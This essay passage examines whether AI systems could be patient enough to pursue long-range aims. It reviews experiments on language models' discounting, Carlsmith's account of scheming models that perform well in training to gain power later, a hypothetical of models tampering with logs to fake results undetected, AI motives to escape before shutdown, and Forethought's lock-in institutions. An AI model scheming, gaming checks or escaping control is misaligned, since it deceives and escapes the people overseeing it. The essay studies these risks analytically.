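The calculation for a war of conquest gives the same result for a president and an AI system if they have the same discount rate and the same chance of surviving. Premise 4 of the argument from short horizons, that an AI need not discount distant gains as leaders do, therefore raises the same questions as the claims about states. An AI system may be impatient. People may switch it off or change its goals by retraining it. Its successors may have different goals, and it may have no way to bind them. Historians can judge states on these points from centuries of records, but for AI systems researchers have a few experiments on impatience, some facts about how companies run their models, and many arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

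### Small sums now or larger ones later

Psychologists measure impatience by offering people choices such as 55 dollars today or 75 dollars in 61 days. They often summarise the answers with a formula in which a sum *A* due in *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, so a higher *k* means more impatience. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) put 27 standard questions of this kind to language models and found values of *k* below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, a figure that matches the control group in a 1999 study of heroin users. Someone with a *k* of 0.013 values the 75 dollars at about 42 and takes the 55 today, while a model with a *k* a third as large values them at about 59 and chooses to wait.

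On this measure, the models discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. The two models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues name here are small versions of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the smaller one became more present-biased and the larger one more patient.

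The table shows what a benefit of 100 would be worth at longer delays under these rates, with the state and the average leader from the earlier calculations included for comparison.

| Who is waiting | 100 days | One year | Fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, *k* = 0.013 | 43 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Model, *k* 3 times lower | 70 | 39 | 1.3 |
| Model, *k* 8 times lower | 86 | 63 | 3.3 |
| Leader with a 24% exit rate who cares only about time in office | 93 | 75 | almost 0 |
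| State | 99.6 | 98.5 | 48 |

Taken literally, the results imply that both the people and the models are less patient over a year than a politician with a one in four chance of losing office. But many people with a high *k* on this test also pay into pensions, so the test is a poor guide to how they treat large sums or long delays. Its questions involve less than a hundred dollars and waits of up to about six months. The results suggest that these two models wait more readily than people for a small sum, but they do not show how a system would weigh anything fifty years away.

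Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that as models get larger, their choices about delayed money fit this kind of curve better and a constant yearly rate worse. The curve is steep at first and then flattens, so it gives the distant future more weight than a constant rate that fits the same short-term choices. One possible explanation, which the experiments do not test, is that a model trained on the writing of millions of people reproduces a mixture of their attitudes. When different discount rates are mixed, the combined rate also falls with distance, as it does on a council of patient and impatient members.

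### Answers that depend on the question

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found a pattern that is hard to interpret as any kind of patience. The study varied both the delay and the extra payment for waiting, and estimated how much extra a model needed before it was as likely to wait as not. For anyone who discounts the future, that amount rises with the delay. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, it fell. For the version with 8 billion parameters it rose, though that model discounted short delays only weakly.

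Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, asked twelve models to choose between sums of about 20 cents paid a few weeks apart. They told each model to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their answers by close to the maximum the test allowed. GPT-4o discounted later payments more heavily when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, and the answers of a small Llama model were scattered. The two responsive models favoured later payments when told to act as a finance minister, and earlier ones when told to imagine living through a national disaster. When told to act as an AI, they chose as if they were future-oriented.

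Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could match a choice to a deadline. They offered 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 dollars in ten years, and told the models when the results would be judged. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, but their main model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, chose the larger one about half the time. Its answer depended on the order of the options and almost not at all on the size of the reward. Of 29 other models, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, made the right choice at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. The test measures whether a model reasons properly about time, which any long-range planner would have to do, but a model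 could pass it and still be very impatient.

Even consistent answers about imaginary money would reveal little about a model's motives. A person who chooses 75 dollars in 61 days over 55 dollars now has to wait for the money, but a model gives up nothing because it never receives either sum. Even an impatient person should choose the later sum if they can borrow cheaply, since the extra 20 dollars is far more than the cost of the loan, so a model's choice of the later sum may reflect knowledge of finance. Tak and colleagues found that models which reasoned before answering mostly maximised expected gains, as if they were solving an exercise. And if the same model is patient when prompted to act as a finance minister but impatient when prompted to imagine a disaster, its patience is a trait of the character in the prompt.

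Developers may be able to set an AI system's time horizon directly, which voters cannot do with a president. Rios-Sialer and colleagues located the layers of the Qwen3 model that most affected its choices between sooner and later options, partly by copying internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the answer changed. They then added a fixed pattern to the activity in one of those layers. At a strong setting, the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4, and the model's free writing shifted from dealing with emergencies towards strategy. A still stronger setting made the writing worse. This evidence is only suggestive, because the method has so far worked on one small model and mostly on one kind of question.

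### Whether training rewards long-range goals

A better test than a questionnaire would be whether a system gives up success at its current task for a result that comes after the task ends. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that earns a higher score. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "episode" for the period over which training actively pushes the model to do well. For an AI programmer, an episode might be the work on a single piece of software. Caring about what happens after the episode does not raise the score, so a long-range goal would have to arise some other way.

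Carlsmith describes two ways in which training might give a model long-range goals. A model may acquire such a goal early in training because the goal happens to produce good scores. For example, an AI programmer that cared about keeping a company's software in good order for decades would do well on individual tasks. Alternatively, training may create a long-range goal later, once the model understands that it is in training. A model with the goal of gaining power in the future has a reason to score well now, so that developers keep and deploy it. Almost any long-range goal would give it that reason, whereas few short-range goals lead to good scores. Making the model a "schemer" of this kind may therefore be an easy way for training to improve its performance.

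Carlsmith also gives reasons why this may not happen. Until a model understands its situation, training penalises any long-range goal that lowers its score on the present task. A schemer must also keep working out how good behaviour now serves its plans, and this extra reasoning may reduce its performance. Carlsmith estimates about a 25 per cent chance that a model would do well in training largely to gain power later. The estimate applies to a model that is somewhat better than human, has coherent goals, understands its situation and has been trained on long, varied, real-world tasks. He thinks training on shorter tasks would reduce the risk, and more powerful models would increase it.

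In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that long-range planning would give an AI much advantage. They accept that AI will surpass people in many skills, but argue that extra intelligence helps very little beyond a certain time horizon. They compare strategy to weather forecasting, where a powerful computer model beats a rule of thumb by a wide margin for tomorrow but barely at all for next month. They also cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large companies did worse than doctors, although running a company involves planning further ahead.

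In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, and any action may lead to a dead end, few attempts reach it. With a 1 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, about 37 per cent of attempts get through a hundred steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through a thousand. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train AI systems on short-term objectives, and they see no reason why such training should reliably produce a long-term goal unrelated to the objective. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a company run wholly by AI, and think the human executive would do about as well as the AI one.

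Barak and Edelman wrote in late 2022 that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games. Developers have since used it to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-reasoner, so that part of their case is weaker now. Their point about forecasting concerns how well an actor can plan, but an actor can be patient without planning cleverly. Norway's fund provides for the next century by buying and holding shares and bonds. An AI that cared about the distant future could likewise gather resources and wait, as Yampolskiy fears.

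One commenter on the essay argued that companies may accidentally give AI models long-range goals. Suppose a company judges an AI programmer by what happens in the first hour after its code goes live. Some models will learn to fake good results, perhaps by tampering with the logs. The company discovers the tampering weeks later and trains its models against it. This training favours models that do not tamper, but also models that tamper only when nobody will ever find out, which requires planning weeks ahead. If 5 per cent of models have long-range goals and the rest cheat whenever they can, removing those that cheat leaves the 5 per cent. The commenter guessed that tampering had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a serious problem.

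Another participant replied that a dishonest AI would harm a company, as a dishonest employee would, so the company would have good reason to fix the problem properly. Others expected companies to train away only the visible symptoms, much as doctors overuse antibiotics. Nobody in this exchange had direct evidence that training lengthens a model's horizon, so this remains only a plausible mechanism.

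### How long an AI system lasts

AI models stay in service for much less time than states survive, since states have died at a rate of only about 0.5 per cent a year. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its API that July. GPT-4 stayed in ChatGPT from March 2023 to April 2025, half the average time a national leader spends in office. A system that expected two years of service and cared about nothing afterwards would value the project that costs 1 and pays 0.05 a year at about 0.05, a third of its value to the average leader.

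But retirement is not much like death, because a company can keep a model's weights, the file of parameters that defines it, and run it again later. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A single conversation may end within minutes while thousands of others continue on copies of the same model. How much any of these endings matters depends on the system's goals. Being switched off would matter to a system whose goal was to keep running. A system whose goal was to have a harbour built, by anyone, would have a legacy weight of 1 and no reason to discount for its own retirement, but it would have to discount for the chance that its successors would abandon the harbour.

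Frequent replacement makes waiting much harder for an AI system. Carlsmith asks whether a model's values, even if they survived one round of training, would last until the model could no longer be retrained. A hostile model that expects a successor with different aims to replace it within a year cannot wait for decades. It can act soon, with poor odds of success, or hope that later models share its goals.

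Replacing AI systems often gives humans some protection against a patient AI, but it also gives a system that values its own operation a stronger motive to escape early. In the model of confrontation described earlier, with a γ of 0.99, raising the chance of shutdown at each step from 5 to 50 per cent cuts the value of staying under human control from about 17*r* to 2*r* but doesn't change the value of breaking free.

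### Copies, errors and resets

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the strongest case that AI could hold to an aim for longer than any state. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. It argues that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued a chosen goal for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. The paper focuses on whether this is feasible and largely leaves aside how likely anyone is to do it.

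Forethought first considers how an institution could store its aims. A written constitution records only a little of what its framers thought, but an institution could keep an AI system that understood the framers' aims and could answer questions about new cases. Computers can also correct errors by comparing copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong on some item, the majority will be wrong roughly 0.03 per cent of the time, and with five copies roughly 0.001 per cent. An earthquake might destroy all the copies in one building, so the institution would keep copies around the world.

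Error correction preserves data, but the goals of a system that keeps learning may still change. They may be mixed up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, or the concepts that define them may change meaning. Forethought proposes limiting how much power goes to systems that have learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could start up an unchanged copy of the original, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgement. It could also give several copies the facts in different orders and check whether they agree. It could frequently return systems in routine jobs to a tested state, and have others supervise those that need long experience.

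If an argument regularly changed the systems' views, a cautious institution could keep that argument away from them. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technical progress so that no unfamiliar questions came up. Such an institution would avoid goal drift much as the Swedish foresters did, by not reconsidering the purpose of the oaks.

The paper also lists ageing and death among the reasons past governments failed to last, along with foreign intervention, new technology and internal rebellion. It cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought that the death of leaders was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg, who calculated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Sandberg's result fits the records of national leaders, few of whom die of natural causes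 in office.

On those figures, an AI ruler's freedom from ageing would matter less than its independence from human supporters. Most dictators who fall are overthrown by people close to them, and Forethought points out that if AI systems did the work of the army and the police, there would be no human soldiers or police to join a coup.

All this depends on developers being able to give an AI a goal and confirm that the AI has adopted it, which they cannot yet do reliably. Forethought expects that they could with enough time and effort, but acknowledges that it cannot rule out every source of drift. Present systems are far from the institution Forethought describes. Companies deliberately change how their models behave with each round of training, and a few words in a prompt can change how patient some models appear. According to Carlsmith, a model that behaved well in training to protect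 its goals might still fail to protect them, because training would keep adjusting the model.

An institution that kept its own goal perfectly would also have to deal with other institutions. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a later summary of related research, adds to the list of stabilising technologies the ability of people to live indefinitely or to keep their own beliefs from changing. A reader asked in response what would happen if several such undying institutions had conflicting values and fought until some were gone. The future would then depend on which ones won, and an institution's goal could be lost even if the institution never changed it. The 2023 paper avoids this difficulty by assuming that one institution dominates the rest.

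### Successors that disagree

Copies of one AI model have less reason to distrust each other's decisions than alternating political parties do, since they start with identical weights. A company that runs a model in thousands of separate conversations is a little like a state that changes its prime minister every few minutes and always appoints the same person. If the model has goals for results in the world, one copy can leave work for the next to finish.

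Copies stop agreeing if each wants something for itself. Forethought raises this problem for computer emulations of human brains, which might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict. Successive versions of a model are more like successive governments than like copies, because the company may have changed what the new version is for.

Even a single system can make a plan that it later abandons. Suppose its choices follow the curve in the questionnaire with a *k* of 0.0043. It prefers 55 dollars now to 65 dollars in 61 days, which it values at about 51 dollars. If both delays are a year longer, it values the 55 dollars at about 21.4 and the 65 at about 23, so it plans to wait for the 65. Once the year has passed, it takes the 55 instead, like the divided council. If the results in *Utility Engineering* carry over to real decisions, which nobody has shown, large models would share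 this human weakness even though they do not age.

### Promises between humans and AI

States bind their successors through contracts, courts and constitutions, with mixed success. An AI system has no settled legal means of doing so, and its promises would also be hard to trust. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Goldstein, explains why by drawing on research on war. War destroys some of what both sides are fighting over, so there is usually a bargain both would prefer. They may still fight if one side is gaining strength, because that side cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely between humans and AI systems, whose abilities may grow quickly and in jumps.

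Suppose humans and AI systems dispute an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently give the winner all of it and cost each side 10 a year. Humans would have a 70 per cent chance of winning now but only a 30 per cent chance in five years. By fighting now, they can expect 60 a year. In five years the AI systems could expect 60 a year by fighting, so humans would have to settle for at most 40. The best offer the AI systems can credibly make is therefore all 100 a year for five years and 40 a year after that.

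At the discount rate used earlier, a state places only about 7 per cent of the future's value in the first five years, so it values the offer at about 44 a year and fights. A leader with a 24 per cent exit rate who cares only about time in office places about 76 per cent of the value in those years, so the leader values the offer at about 86 a year and accepts it. Here patience on the human side causes the war, as it could have done for the Americans who wanted to strike before the Soviet arsenal grew. Goldstein's remedies include capping increases in AI capabilities and letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. Both are meant to produce a bargain that will still suit the stronger party later.

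### States that borrow the machine's patience

Governments could also use the techniques that would make an AI's aims last. Forethought's 2023 paper is about institutions that people might set up, and a state is the most obvious candidate. Its later summary describes an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Copies would be kept in many places, and the working versions could be checked against the original for drift. The summary compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. An AI of this kind could also guard a treaty or a fund for future generations. Forethought suggests that rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise, which would give them a stronger commitment device than any they have now.

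Even impatient rulers might want institutions that last for centuries. Forethought expects AI to speed up technical and political change so much that leaders might need far more stable institutions to stay safe and in power for their own lifetimes. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant checks, extending the arrangement by centuries might take little extra effort. Kings introduced primogeniture for similarly immediate reasons. If governments did this, the difference between a short-sighted state and a patient AI would shrink, but a state could also fix a harmful aim more firmly than any dynasty did.

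The AI guardian would be only as independent as the people controlling it allowed. A government that could order its retraining would have as much power over it as Norway's parliament has over the oil fund, and a future minister who wanted the money could try to have the guardian retrained to release it.
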